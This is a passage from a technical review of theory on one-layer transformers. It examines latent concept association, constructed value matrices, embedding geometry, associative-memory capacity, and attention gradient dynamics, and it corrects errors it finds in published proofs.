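where $|\mathcal{N}(y)|$ is the number of tokens that can serve as clues to the target $y$. The proof starts from a known inequality, which limits the chance that the observed fractions differ from their probabilities by more than some amount Δ. If no fraction is off by more than Δ, then no logit is off by more than $m\Delta$, and the difference between two logits is off by at most $2m\Delta$. The prediction is correct as long as this is smaller than the expected gap between the target and its closest rival. Jiang and colleagues use $g$ as a lower bound on that gap.

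For three attributes, β = 1 and an error rate of 5%, $g$ is 0.233. The first term in the braces is then about 68,000 and the second about 93,000, so the theorem requires a context of about 93,000 tokens to recover one of eight answers. For eight attributes, it requires about 24 million tokens. The experiments use contexts of 64 to 256 tokens, which are too short for the theorem to apply, whether or not its other premises hold.

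The proof also contains a slip in the last step of the bound on the gap, which uses the weights $e^{-D_H/\beta}$ without dividing them by their sum $Z$. As a result, the stated lower bound in the eight-token case, 0.233, exceeds the true gap of 0.204. Dividing by $Z$, which is 1.559 in this case, gives a valid bound of 0.149. Jiang's dissertation repeats the proof with the same omission.

Restoring $Z$ multiplies the required length by $Z^2$, raising it from about 93,000 to about 227,000 tokens. The theorem still holds, because $Z$ is fixed for any given $m$ and β, and a sufficiently long context still makes the error arbitrarily small. But $Z$ grows with the number of attributes, reaching 11.3 for $m = 8$, so the corrected length rises faster with $m$ than in the published formula.

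Both figures are far above what the construction needs, and the published length is about 2,000 times longer than necessary in this case. The sequence 000 and its rival 011 share the neighbours 001 and 010, so the choice between them depends only on whether 100 appears more often than 111. In a context of 64 tokens, 100 appears about 15 times on average and 111 about twice, and that order rarely reverses by chance. A Chernoff bound limits how often a sum of independent draws strays far from its average. Applying it to each of the seven rivals and adding the results guarantees an error rate below 5% from 44 tokens and below 0.6% at 64.

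The same calculation can include noise. With eight attributes, 256 tokens and half the draws from noise, the construction's error rate is below 6% if the embeddings are orthonormal and attention is uniform. So the hand-built matrix is a plausible solution at the lengths Jiang and colleagues use, even though their theorem doesn't cover those lengths.

### Why an identity matrix fails

Jiang and colleagues examine whether attention could produce the answer without the value matrix by setting $W_V$ to the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The logit of $t$ is then the dot product of $t$'s embedding and $h(x)$, the vector that attention has gathered.

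Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so $h(x)$ is a weighted average of embeddings and must lie in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. To be classified correctly, $h(x)$ must also lie in the region of points that have a larger dot product with the target's embedding than with any other. Jiang and colleagues argue that a random context will often put $h(x)$ outside this second region, and that the value matrix helps by moving it.

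If the embeddings are orthonormal and the target never appears in the context, a network with an identity value matrix always predicts the wrong token, whatever its attention weights are. With three tokens, the convex hull is a triangle with one embedding at each corner, and the network predicts the token whose corner is nearest to $h(x)$. Because the target is not in the context, $h(x)$ lies on the side opposite the target's corner, where one of the other two corners is always nearer. The same holds for any number of tokens, because the target's embedding is orthogonal to every embedding in the average. Its logit is therefore zero, while every token in the context has a positive logit.

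Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result in Lemma 2. They show that in a noiseless version of the task, where all clues are at distance 1 from the target, the constructed matrix has an error rate of zero while the identity matrix has an error rate above zero. To prove the second part, they use a context that repeats a single token $j$, for which the identity matrix predicts $j$. The proof doesn't need such an unusual context, since any context without the target would work.

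The claim that the constructed matrix has zero error is slightly too strong. Every context token is a neighbour of the target, so the target's logit is always 1, the highest possible value. But if the target is 000 and the context contains only 001 and 010, every context token is also a neighbour of 011, so 000 and 011 tie. With three attributes, a context of ten tokens contains only one or two distinct tokens about 5% of the time, and the chance is negligible at 64 tokens.

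### What training produces

Bietti and colleagues' analysis of gradients gives a reason to expect training to produce something like the hand-built matrix. They show that the gradient depends on the average input for each target. If the embeddings are orthonormal and fixed, attention is uniform, and $W_V$ starts at zero, then the average input for a target is the sum of all embeddings weighted by how often each token appears in that target's contexts. The first step of gradient descent therefore links each target $t$ to each context token $t'$ with a weight proportional to $p(t' \mid t) - 1/V$, which is how much more often $t'$ appears with $t$ than on average.

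In the eight-token case, this difference is 0.111 for tokens at distance 1, −0.038 at distance 2, −0.093 at distance 3 and −0.125 for the target itself. Only the distance-1 links are positive, and these are the links in Jiang and colleagues' formula. In a related result, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) finds that the leading term of the value matrix combines a summary of the context with a table of which tokens tend to follow which.

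The formula counts only tokens at distance 1 from the target. Further training should make the matrix differ from it, because more distant tokens are also evidence. With eight attributes and the default noise, a token at distance 1 is 9.4 times as likely to appear as a token that only noise could produce. The ratio is 4.1 at distance 2 and 2.1 at distance 3, so giving the more distant tokens some weight should lower the network's loss.

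Jiang and colleagues made the comparison experimentally. By default, they trained all parts of the network together with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, and tested it on 1,024 new contexts from the same distribution. They then replaced the trained value matrix with one built from the formula, using the network's own trained embeddings, and measured the accuracy again. As a control, they tried a matrix of the same form that links each answer to $m$ randomly chosen tokens instead of its neighbours. They did this for five to eight attributes and a range of embedding dimensions, with five runs each.

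Accuracy did not fall much with the constructed matrix, and it fell more with the random one. Both matrices are sums of the same number of outer products of the same embeddings, so the difference in accuracy must come from which tokens they link. The claim in the appendix, that the swap preserves accuracy "to some extent", is weaker than the one in the main text. The swap shows that the constructed matrix can do the trained matrix's job in that network, but not that the two have similar entries.

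Jiang and colleagues compared the matrices more directly using singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of outer products ordered by size. They kept the $m$ largest terms of each matrix and measured the smallest principal angle between the spaces these terms span, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. For each number of attributes from five to eight, the average angle over five runs was smaller between the trained and constructed matrices than between the trained matrix and either a random construction or a matrix of random Gaussian numbers.

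This is weaker evidence than the swap, because the smallest angle reflects only the best-aligned pair of directions. Two eight-dimensional spaces that share one direction and differ in the other seven would have a smallest angle of zero. Keeping $m$ terms is also somewhat arbitrary. For eight attributes and orthonormal embeddings, the constructed matrix has two terms of size 8 and sixteen of size 6, so keeping eight terms includes only six of the sixteen equal ones. With trained embeddings, the terms may differ in size, but then the embeddings affect which directions are compared.

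*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a closer match between theory and training on a different task. Its network labels a new point by finding the most similar examples in its prompt, working in several steps. The main experiments fix the value matrix at its theoretical form. In an additional experiment, the value and attention matrices started from random values and trained together, and the learned value matrix still had the predicted structure, with all nonzero entries close to 1. Jiang and colleagues do not report such entry-by-entry agreement for their task.

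Jiang and colleagues' remaining experiment tested whether the value matrix has to be trained. They compared ordinary training with training in which $W_V$ was frozen as the identity matrix, using contexts of 64 and 128 tokens and ten runs for each setting. Freezing the matrix lowered accuracy, especially at 64 tokens. They take this as support for Lemma 2 in a more general setting, but the lemma assumes orthonormal embeddings, and the embeddings in these networks could change during training. Had the embeddings stayed orthonormal, the frozen networks would have been wrong on nearly every context at both lengths, since the target is the least frequent token on average even with noise. The smaller drop in accuracy at 128 tokens means that the frozen networks connected the clues to the answer in another way, which had to be through the embeddings because the value matrix was fixed and attention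 could only average.

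## How embeddings represent shared concepts

A network whose value matrix is the identity can still solve latent concept association if its embeddings reflect the concepts. In the eight-token case, where this network always gave the wrong answer with orthonormal embeddings, each token can instead have a vector with one entry per attribute, +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. The context tokens 001, 010 and 100 then become (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Uniform attention averages them to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), whose signs match the majority value of each attribute. This average has a dot product of 1 with the target 000, ⅓ with each context token and less than zero with every other token.

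For eight attributes and the default noise, a normal approximation gives this vote an accuracy of about 70% with 64 context tokens and 94% with 128. This is consistent with the earlier result from Jiang and colleagues, in which freezing the value matrix as the identity reduced accuracy more at 64 tokens than at 128. The arrangement also fits 256 tokens in 8 dimensions, whereas orthonormal embeddings would need 256.

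### Interference between overlapping embeddings

At most $d$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions therefore has embeddings that overlap, meaning that their dot products are not all zero. Training can change which tokens overlap, but it can't remove much of the overlap. For 256 vectors of length one in 32 dimensions, the root-mean-square dot product between different vectors is at least 0.166 in any arrangement, and about 0.177 for random directions.

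In the network with the constructed value matrix, overlap affects the logit of a token $t$ twice:

$$f_t(x) = \sum_{k} \langle W_E(t), W_E(k)\rangle\,\phi_k(x), \qquad \phi_k(x) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_1(k)} \langle W_E(j), h(x)\rangle .$$

$h(x)$ is the vector that attention gathers, and $\phi_k$ is meant to measure how much of the context consists of neighbours of $k$. When embeddings overlap, tokens that are not neighbours of $k$ also contribute to $\phi_k$, and the sum over $k$ mixes the scores of the other answers into the logit of $t$. Orthonormal embeddings remove both kinds of interference, leaving only $\phi_t$ in the logit.

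Jiang and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network. When the embeddings had more dimensions than there were tokens ($d > V$), freezing them did not reduce accuracy, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. When they had fewer dimensions than tokens, accuracy was considerably lower than in networks with trained embeddings.

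### The geometry of trained embeddings

To see what the trained embeddings had learned, Jiang and colleagues plotted the average inner product of two tokens against their Hamming distance. In networks with $d < V$, the plot roughly followed this rule, their equation 5.2:

$$\langle W_E(t), W_E(t')\rangle = \begin{cases} b_0 & t = t' \\ -a\,D_H(t,t') + b & t \neq t' \end{cases} \qquad a > 0,\; b_0 > b .$$

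The inner product of two tokens' embeddings falls by $a$ for each additional concept on which the tokens differ. A token's inner product with itself, $b_0$, is larger than this linear pattern would give for zero differences.

Embeddings that follow equation 5.2 can be constructed explicitly. If $s_t$ is the vector of +1s and −1s that represents token $t$ in the cube arrangement, then $s_t \cdot s_{t'} = m - 2D_H(t,t')$, which falls linearly with distance. When $b \ge am/2$, the embeddings can consist of $\sqrt{a/2}\,s_t$, one coordinate that is the same for all tokens, and a private coordinate for each token with the value $\sqrt{b_0-b}$. The first part represents the concepts, and the private coordinates distinguish the tokens.

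Lemma 5 bounds the rank of the embedding matrix by $m+2$ when there are no private coordinates ($b_0 = b$). For eight attributes, the 256 embeddings therefore span at most 10 dimensions. The construction gives a tighter limit of $m+1$, or 9 dimensions, with eight for the concepts and one for the shared coordinate.

The private coordinates require far more dimensions. If $b_0$ is even slightly larger than $b$, the matrix of inner products has rank at least $V-1$, so with 256 tokens, equation 5.2 can hold exactly only if the embeddings have at least 255 dimensions. A network with 32-dimensional embeddings can follow the equation only on average, with individual pairs scattered around the line. The plots show averages, so they are compatible with this limit.

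The rule also predicts the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be large for the concept directions and small for directions that only distinguish tokens. Jiang and colleagues found gaps between the top and bottom values in networks with seven or eight attributes and 32 or 64 dimensions, which supports an approximately low-rank structure. With eight attributes, a gap immediately after the eighth or ninth largest value would link that structure more closely to the concepts.

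Theorem 4 states that embeddings with this geometry can solve the task. It has the same constructed value matrix, uniform attention and noiseless contexts as Theorem 1, but its embeddings obey equation 5.2 exactly instead of being orthonormal. If $b$ is positive, $a$ is small enough, and $b_0$ and the context length are large enough, the error rate can be as low as desired.

The limit on $a$ is very strict:

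$$0 < a < \frac{2e^{1/\beta}}{(V-2)\,m^2}.$$

For eight attributes and β = 1, $a$ must be below 0.00034, so the inner products at distances 1 and 8 can differ by at most 0.0024. The last step of the proof also requires $b_0$ to exceed $b$ by more than 4. Embeddings that meet these conditions are almost orthogonal, apart from a component that all tokens share. They need at least $V-1$ dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the small networks in which the geometry appeared.

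### Theorem 3 and its premise

Theorem 3 assumes an identity value matrix and the same noiseless version of the task as Theorem 1. If the network's probabilities equal the true posterior for every context, the inner product of any two different tokens' embeddings is a linear function $-a\,D_H + b$ for some $a > 0$.

The proof considers a context that repeats one token $i$, $L$ times. Attention weights sum to one, so attention gathers exactly $W_E(i)$, whatever the weights are. The network's log-odds between two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ must then match the true log-odds:

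$$\big(W_E(y_1)-W_E(y_2)\big)^{\!\top} W_E(i) = \frac{L}{\beta}\big(D_H(i,y_2)-D_H(i,y_1)\big).$$

For this to hold for every choice of different tokens, the inner product must fall by $a = L/\beta$ with each extra disagreement.

No network satisfies the premise. Without noise, the target never appears in its own context, so any token already in the context has a posterior probability of exactly zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, which can approach zero only as the differences between logits grow without limit.

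With an identity value matrix, the network can't approach the true posterior in every context. If the context consists only of repetitions of the token with the longest embedding, that token's logit is the squared length of its embedding, and no other token's embedding can have a larger dot product with it. The network therefore assigns the repeated token at least as much probability as any other, although its correct probability is zero.

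The conclusion also follows from a weaker premise, that the network matches the relative probabilities of answers absent from the context. The proof compares only those answers, and a network can match their relative probabilities. Suppose attention is uniform and the inner product is $-(L/\beta)D_H + b$ for every pair, including a token with itself. Each token's logit is then a constant minus its total distance from the context divided by β, which is the correct rule for absent tokens. For the context 001, 010, 100 at β = 1, the true posterior of 000 is 69%. The network still ranks 000 first but gives it only 39%, because it wrongly assigns 43% to the three context tokens together.

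In networks trained with an identity value matrix, Jiang and colleagues found a mostly linear relationship and took this to confirm Theorem 3. But by default their training data contained noise, which changes the ideal relationship. With eight attributes, a context token one step from a candidate counts for 0.83 more units of log-probability than a token two steps away. Between seven and eight steps, the difference is only 0.01. The ideal curve therefore flattens with distance, so something other than the theorem's proof must explain the near-straight line in the experiment.

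### Where the geometry could come from

Embeddings may come to represent shared concepts through the statistics they pick up early in training. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) studied embeddings that start with very small random values. These first reflect the simplest statistic of each token, the distribution of labels that occur with it, and only later reflect statistics that also involve other context tokens. In an addition task, the embeddings of numbers first formed an ordered line and then separated into odd and even. Simpler statistics come first because gradient terms that involve more context tokens contain more embedding factors, so they are tiny while the embeddings are small.

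In latent concept association, the simplest statistic of a context token is the probability distribution over targets given that token. The table compares these distributions for pairs of tokens, with eight attributes and the default noise. Each value is the inner product of two distributions divided by the average inner product over all pairs.

| Hamming distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
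|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative inner product | 1.64 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

There is a large drop between a token and its nearest neighbours, then a steady decline that flattens at long distances. This pattern is close to equation 5.2 even before training. Yao and colleagues did not study this task, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but it would explain why the geometry appears even though nothing in the loss rewards it.

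### Topic structure in embeddings or in attention

The cube arrangement showed that embeddings can do some of what the value matrix would otherwise do. Li and colleagues proved a precise version of this for topics, using a one-layer network that fills in hidden words in documents generated by the topic model described earlier. The theorems assume squared loss and infinitely long documents, in which every word of a chosen topic appears equally often.

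In one case, attention is uniform, the value matrix is the identity, and only the embeddings train. At the optimum, a word's average inner product with the words of its own topic exceeds its average with those of any other topic by

$$\frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-p_c)\,p_m},$$

where $v$ is the number of words per topic, $p_m$ is the share of positions the network has to predict, and $p_c$ is the share of those positions where the original word stays visible. In the other case, the embeddings are fixed and orthonormal, attention is again uniform, and only the value matrix trains, with a slight penalty on large weights. Its entries for words of the same topic exceed the others by exactly the same amount. With the values from their experiments ($v = 10$, $p_m = 0.15$, $p_c = 0.1$), the gap is 0.116 in both cases.

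The result for embeddings can hold even when no two different words are similar, because the average similarity over a topic includes each word's similarity to itself. Orthogonal embeddings of the right length, for example, satisfy it. They work because an infinitely long document contains every word of its topics in the right proportions, so the network only has to reproduce them. Li and colleagues note this diagonal pattern, in which each word is similar only to itself, as a special case, though a network with fewer dimensions than words can't use it.

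In experiments on synthetic documents, training only the embeddings or only the value matrix gave a loss only slightly worse than training everything. Attention weights can also encode topic structure. With the value matrix fixed at its optimum, and under further assumptions about the number of topics, the best attention weights are larger on average between words of the same topic. When all the matrices were trained together from small initial values, the value matrix grew first, over roughly 400 steps, followed by the query and key matrices.

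Li and colleagues also examined language models trained on ordinary text. They assigned words to 100 topics fitted to Wikipedia, kept only the most typical words of each topic, and compared word pairs from the same topic with pairs from different topics. These are their ratios for the strictest word selection.

| Model | Embedding similarity, same topic ÷ different topic | Attention weight, same topic ÷ different topic |
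|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both components reflect topics in every trained model. The ratios don't show which model reflects topics most strongly, because a ratio of similarities also depends on how similar unrelated words are. If all embeddings have a large part in common, even a clear topic difference gives a ratio close to 1.

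These results make it hard to attribute the representation of concepts to one component. In the one-layer network, the logits depend on the embeddings and the value matrix through the product $W_E^\top W_V W_E$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_E$ with $MW_E$ and $W_V$ with $M^{-\top}W_VM^{-1}$, and adjusting the query and key weights to match, leaves the predictions unchanged, though the new embeddings can have different inner products. The predictions alone therefore can't show which component contains the structure. Freezing a component tests whether the others can compensate for it, but gives little evidence about what it does when all the components train together.

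### How many associations overlapping embeddings can store

Overlap between embeddings causes interference, but it also lets a memory store more than one pair per dimension. With orthonormal embeddings, a $d \times d$ matrix can store at most $d$ one-to-one pairs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that the matrix can store about $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random and fixed.

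The reason is that interference between stored pairs adds up slowly. Suppose the matrix is a sum of outer products of $n$ random pairs. The right output scores about 1. For a wrong output, each stored pair contributes the product of two random overlaps, each about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the contribution is about $1/d$. These contributions have random signs, so $n$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{n}/d$, which stays small as long as $n$ is well below $d^2$.

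*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* determines the exact limit for Gaussian embeddings. The largest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times their typical size, and it has to stay below 1, which gives

$$d^2 = 2\,n\ln n .$$

With high probability, some matrix retrieves every pair if $d^2$ is above this threshold by a fixed percentage, and no matrix does if it is below by a fixed percentage. The plain sum of outer products needs a constant of 8 instead of 2. The proof reaches 2 by reserving a small share of the dimensions to correct the few pairs that the plain sum gets wrong.

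With 256 dimensions, the formula allows about 4,000 pairs, compared with about 1,200 for the plain sum and 256 for orthonormal embeddings. A second result in the same paper puts the limit at about 8,100 pairs under a less demanding criterion, where almost every right answer only has to outscore the average of its strongest 1% of competitors. That is enough to place it among the top 1%.

The formula also gives about 53 dimensions for 256 pairs, far fewer than the 256 dimensions Jiang and colleagues needed for frozen embeddings to suffice. Latent concept association is harder than storing pairs, so the two results are consistent. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* notes that the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about $d$ when several inputs share an output, as they do in latent concept association. The context is also a noisy mixture, which leaves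 smaller gaps between the right answer and the alternatives.

An MLP with $w$ hidden units can store about $wd$ pairs, so a wider MLP can make up for smaller embeddings. For facts that combine $S$ subjects with $R$ relations, the same paper proves that a one-layer transformer can store all $SR$ facts if it has about $SR$ attention weights or about $SR$ MLP weights, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that no answer belongs to two relations and that attention has enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation among irrelevant tokens. In experiments, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total parameter count.

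These theorems establish that suitable weights exist. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, asked what gradient descent can find from a limited number of examples. Each example hides one informative token, which carries a special marker, among $L-1$ random ones, and the network has to learn which output goes with each of $n$ tokens. After three gradient steps on $T$ examples, a network without an MLP succeeds if, up to logarithmic factors,

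$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{n,\; \frac{n^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{T^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

The first term is the storage limit, and the second comes from noise in learning where to attend. With about $n\ln n$ examples and contexts of about $\sqrt{n}$ tokens, the storage limit determines the required $d$. If the context is about as long as the vocabulary, $d$ has to grow in proportion to $n$, and overlap no longer reduces the number of dimensions needed. More examples and longer training both reduce the required $d$. After 16 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, the scaling came close to the storage limit.

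*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different figure by letting the embeddings change. It proves that an embedding dimension of $6R\log n + 1$ is enough for $n$ subjects with $R$ relations each. Each subject's embedding contains a code for each of its $R$ answers, and a small MLP selects the code for the relation in the prompt. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one allows different relations to share answers, so it covers cases like Curie's birthplace and workplace. A version without an MLP uses $R$ attention heads to select the code.

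| Source | Embeddings | What the result guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* | Random, fixed | A matrix exists that stores $n$ pairs | $d^2 \gtrsim n$ |
| *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* | Random, fixed | The exact limit for any matrix | $d^2 = 2n\ln n$ |
| Vural and colleagues | Random, fixed | Three gradient steps learn $n$ pairs | $d^2 \gtrsim \max\{n,\, n^{2/3}L^{8/3}/T^{4/3}\}$ |
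| Ravfogel and colleagues | Constructed for the facts | A transformer exists that recalls $nR$ facts | $d = 6R\log n + 1$ |

The logarithm in the last row is consistent with the square-root scaling of $d$ in the others because the rows count different things. With fixed embeddings, all the facts have to fit into the matrix or the MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues instead store them in the embedding table, which has $n$ rows of about $6R\log n$ numbers, so the total number of parameters is similar.

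The experiments reproduce both kinds of scaling. With trained embeddings, the smallest sufficient dimension $d$ grew with the logarithm of $n$. With frozen random embeddings, it grew in proportion to $n$ when the MLP had a fixed width $w$, and to about $\sqrt{n}$ when the width grew with $d$. Both results for frozen embeddings match the predictions from a limit of $wd$ pairs. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, trained embeddings needed 128 dimensions and frozen ones needed 512.

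A transfer test supports the claim that the facts are in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained MLP, invented new random facts and wrote them into the subject embeddings. The model recalled many of these facts without further training, so the MLP had learned a general way to select answers. When they gave models too few dimensions (24 to 48), between 78% and 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. The errors follow this pattern because the codes within one embedding interfere with each other.

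Language models seem to build much of this structure after the embedding layer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict the output vector of a fact, such as a person's birthplace, from the internal vector at the person's name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the embedding layer and 0.69 at the best later layer, which was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. Names often span several tokens, so part of the increase may come from earlier layers combining those tokens. The probes show that the information is present in linear form, but not that the models use it.

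## How attention learns which context tokens to use

Jiang and colleagues built a network by hand for latent concept association that attends equally to every token. It still finds the target once the context is long enough, even with noise, so the basic task requires little selection among tokens. Selection helps when the last token, which supplies the query, indicates which of the other tokens are clues.

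Even the basic task contains some of this information. The last token is always a clue, so other clues tend to resemble it. With eight attributes and the default settings, a context token that differs from the last one in a single attribute is a clue 68% of the time, compared with 15% for one that differs in all eight. But about 69% of context tokens differ in three to five attributes, where the probability falls from 57% at three to 38% at five, so for most tokens, resemblance to the last one is weak evidence of whether they are clues.

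### A version of the task with two clusters

To give attention a clearer signal, Jiang and colleagues changed which tokens can serve as clues:

$$\mathcal{N}(z^*) = \{z : z_1 = z_1^*\} \setminus \{z^*\}.$$

The first attribute splits the vocabulary into two clusters, and every clue is now in the same cluster as the target. Since the last token is a clue, it shows which cluster the target is in, and any token from the other cluster must be noise.

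When half the draws are noise, about a quarter of the context (64 of 256 tokens) comes from the wrong cluster. Ignoring those tokens raises the share of clues from one half to two thirds. Jiang and colleagues also tried clues that match the target on the first two attributes, which makes four clusters. Ignoring the three wrong ones raises the share of clues to 80%.

Attention can favor the right cluster with very little structure in the query-key weights. Suppose one coordinate of each embedding is +1 or −1 depending on the first attribute. A single nonzero entry in the product of the query and key matrices then gives tokens in the right cluster a higher score than other tokens. A score difference of 3 raises the attention on the right cluster from 75% to 98%.

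Whether this improves accuracy depends on the embeddings. If they are orthonormal and the value matrix follows the hand-built formula, each token raises only the logits of its neighbours within its own cluster. Tokens from the wrong cluster then do not affect the comparison between answers in the right cluster. They could only help an answer from the wrong cluster to win, which almost never happens. With eight attributes and 256 tokens, the target has about 45 neighbours in the context, while each answer from the wrong cluster has 3 or 4. Selection should matter more when embeddings overlap, because every token then changes every logit. Jiang and colleagues report attention maps for this version but do not compare it with uniform attention, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

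### How the loss changes an attention score

Lemma 6 in Jiang and colleagues' paper calculates how the loss responds to the score $u_t$ that token $t$ receives from the last token. Let $n_t$ be the number of times $t$ occurs in the context and $a_t$ the attention weight on each occurrence. Let $r_t = W_E^\top W_V W_E(t)$ be the logits the network would produce if $t$ received all the attention, and $f$ the logits it actually produces. In this notation the lemma is

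$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_t} = g^\top\big(n_t a_t\, r_t - a_t\, f\big), \qquad g = p - e_y .$$

The prediction error $g$ is the model's probabilities $p$ minus $e_y$, a vector with a 1 for the target and zeros elsewhere. The first term in the brackets is what extra attention to $t$ adds to the logits. The second is what the logits lose from the other tokens, which get less attention because the weights must sum to one.

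As printed, the second term lacks a factor of $n_t$. A context that repeats a single token shows the problem. Softmax gives that token all the attention whatever its score is, so the gradient has to be zero, but the printed formula gives a nonzero value. With the factor restored,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_t} = n_t a_t\, g^\top (r_t - f).$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same rule for a single position $j$ in any attention head:

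$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(b_j - \sum_k a_k b_k\Big).$$

Here $s_j$ is position $j$'s score, and $b_j$ is the rate at which the loss rises as its attention weight rises, so a helpful position has a negative $b_j$. Gradient descent raises a position's score if attention to it lowers the loss by more than the current average over all positions, and reduces the score otherwise.

The toy head from the beginning illustrates this rule. It read "capital", "France" and "is", and gave Paris 57%, Lyon 35% and Rome 8%. The table assumes the right answer is Paris.

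| Token | Attention weight | Loss saved per unit of attention | Compared with average | Change in score per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.24 | 0.70 | +0.37 | +0.092 |
| France | 0.67 | 0.23 | −0.09 | −0.062 |
| is | 0.09 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.029 |

"France" loses attention even though it contributes most to the logit of Paris, because it raises the logit of Lyon, the strongest competitor, by just as much. "Capital" instead raises the logit of Rome, which has little probability, so more attention to "capital" improves the prediction.

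Jiang and colleagues explain selection in the cluster task by co-occurrence. Tokens in the same cluster as the last token appear more often, so $n_t$ is larger and their contribution to the gradient is usually larger too. In a context of 256 tokens, a given token from that cluster appears about 1.5 times on average, and one from outside it about 0.5 times. In the corrected formula, however, $n_t$ multiplies both terms, so frequency affects only how fast a token's score changes. The score rises if the token is more useful than average and falls if it is less useful, so a common but unhelpful token would lose attention faster than a rare unhelpful one.

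In the cluster task, the more frequent tokens are also more useful. Tokens from the right cluster increase the probability of answers that are still possible, while tokens from the wrong cluster do so only for impossible answers. An attention score depends on the context token and the last token but not on the target, so training averages the context token's usefulness over all the targets that occur with that pair.

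The trained networks behave as this predicts. In Jiang and colleagues' heat maps, which show the attention between pairs of tokens averaged over ten runs, most of the attention falls within the last token's cluster. The networks trained with four clusters show the corresponding pattern.

The lemma does not prove that training must end there. It gives the slope of the loss at one moment and treats each score as if it could change independently, but the real scores all depend on the same embeddings, query matrix and key matrix. The slope also depends on what the value matrix has already learned. If $W_V$ is zero, every $r_t$ is zero and no score changes.

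### How queries, keys and values specialise together

Agarwal and colleagues also derive the gradient for the value vectors, $v_j = W_V x_j$. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_{ij}$ the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $e_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to what position $i$ gathered, then one step changes a value vector by

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i a_{ij}\, e_i .$$

Training adjusts each value vector to reduce the errors at the positions that attend to it, weighting each position's error by how much that position attends to the vector. A single change can reduce the errors at all of these positions if the errors are similar, but if they conflict, the change is a compromise between them.

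This creates a feedback loop with the rule for scores. In the toy head, one value step with a learning rate of 1 raises the loss that "France" saves from 0.23 to 0.44 per unit of attention, if the prediction error stays as it was. For "capital" the figure rises only from 0.70 to 0.78. "France" gains more because it already had more attention. A token that receives attention becomes more useful, which attracts further attention, so an early preference can reinforce itself. (The calculation lets each value vector move freely. In a real model they share one value matrix, so a change for "France" also affects similar words.)

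The scores stop changing once every position that receives attention is equally useful, but the value vectors keep changing as long as there are errors to correct. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect attention to settle before the values. They compare the process to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and updating each group's centre. Attention weights correspond to the assignments and value vectors to the centres. The researchers note that the analogy is loose because they derive no objective guaranteed to improve at every step.

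One experiment tested a prediction of this view by training a single attention head to predict a sequence drawn from eight symbols. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.3 and otherwise tends to be followed by a nearby one. One version used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout, and the other raised the rate for the values to 0.1. After 1,000 steps, over five random seeds, the loss was 1.970 with the faster values and 2.058 without them. The version with faster values reached the other's final loss in 430 steps on average.

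Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the two schedules approach similar solutions at different speeds, but their results do not yet support this. Uniform guessing among eight symbols gives a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$, so the slower run had barely started to learn, and the faster run had covered less than half the distance to the theoretical minimum of 1.829. A third run, with all learning rates at 0.1, would also be needed to tell whether it matters that the values learn fast or only that the whole model does.

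*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer on sequences from several classes, where some tokens occur in only one class and others occur in all of them. When the query-key weights learn faster, attention concentrates more sharply on the tokens that matter for the task. Sharper attention doesn't necessarily improve prediction, because a token's usefulness depends on how the value weights transform it.

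### Three statistics of a text corpus

The feedback loop can start only after the value and output matrices have learned something, because until then attention has no basis for favoring useful tokens over useless ones. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* works out what those matrices learn first from ordinary text.

The model in this paper consists of $L$ attention layers without MLPs. Each layer has one head, and the model keeps the residual stream, causal masking (no position can read later ones) and a learned score for the distance between positions. Tokens are one-hot vectors, with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. All the weight matrices therefore have one row and one column per token, and their entries directly describe relations between words. A layer computes

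$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{softmax}\big(h^{(l-1)} W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)\top} + \text{position scores}\big)\, h^{(l-1)} V^{(l)},$$

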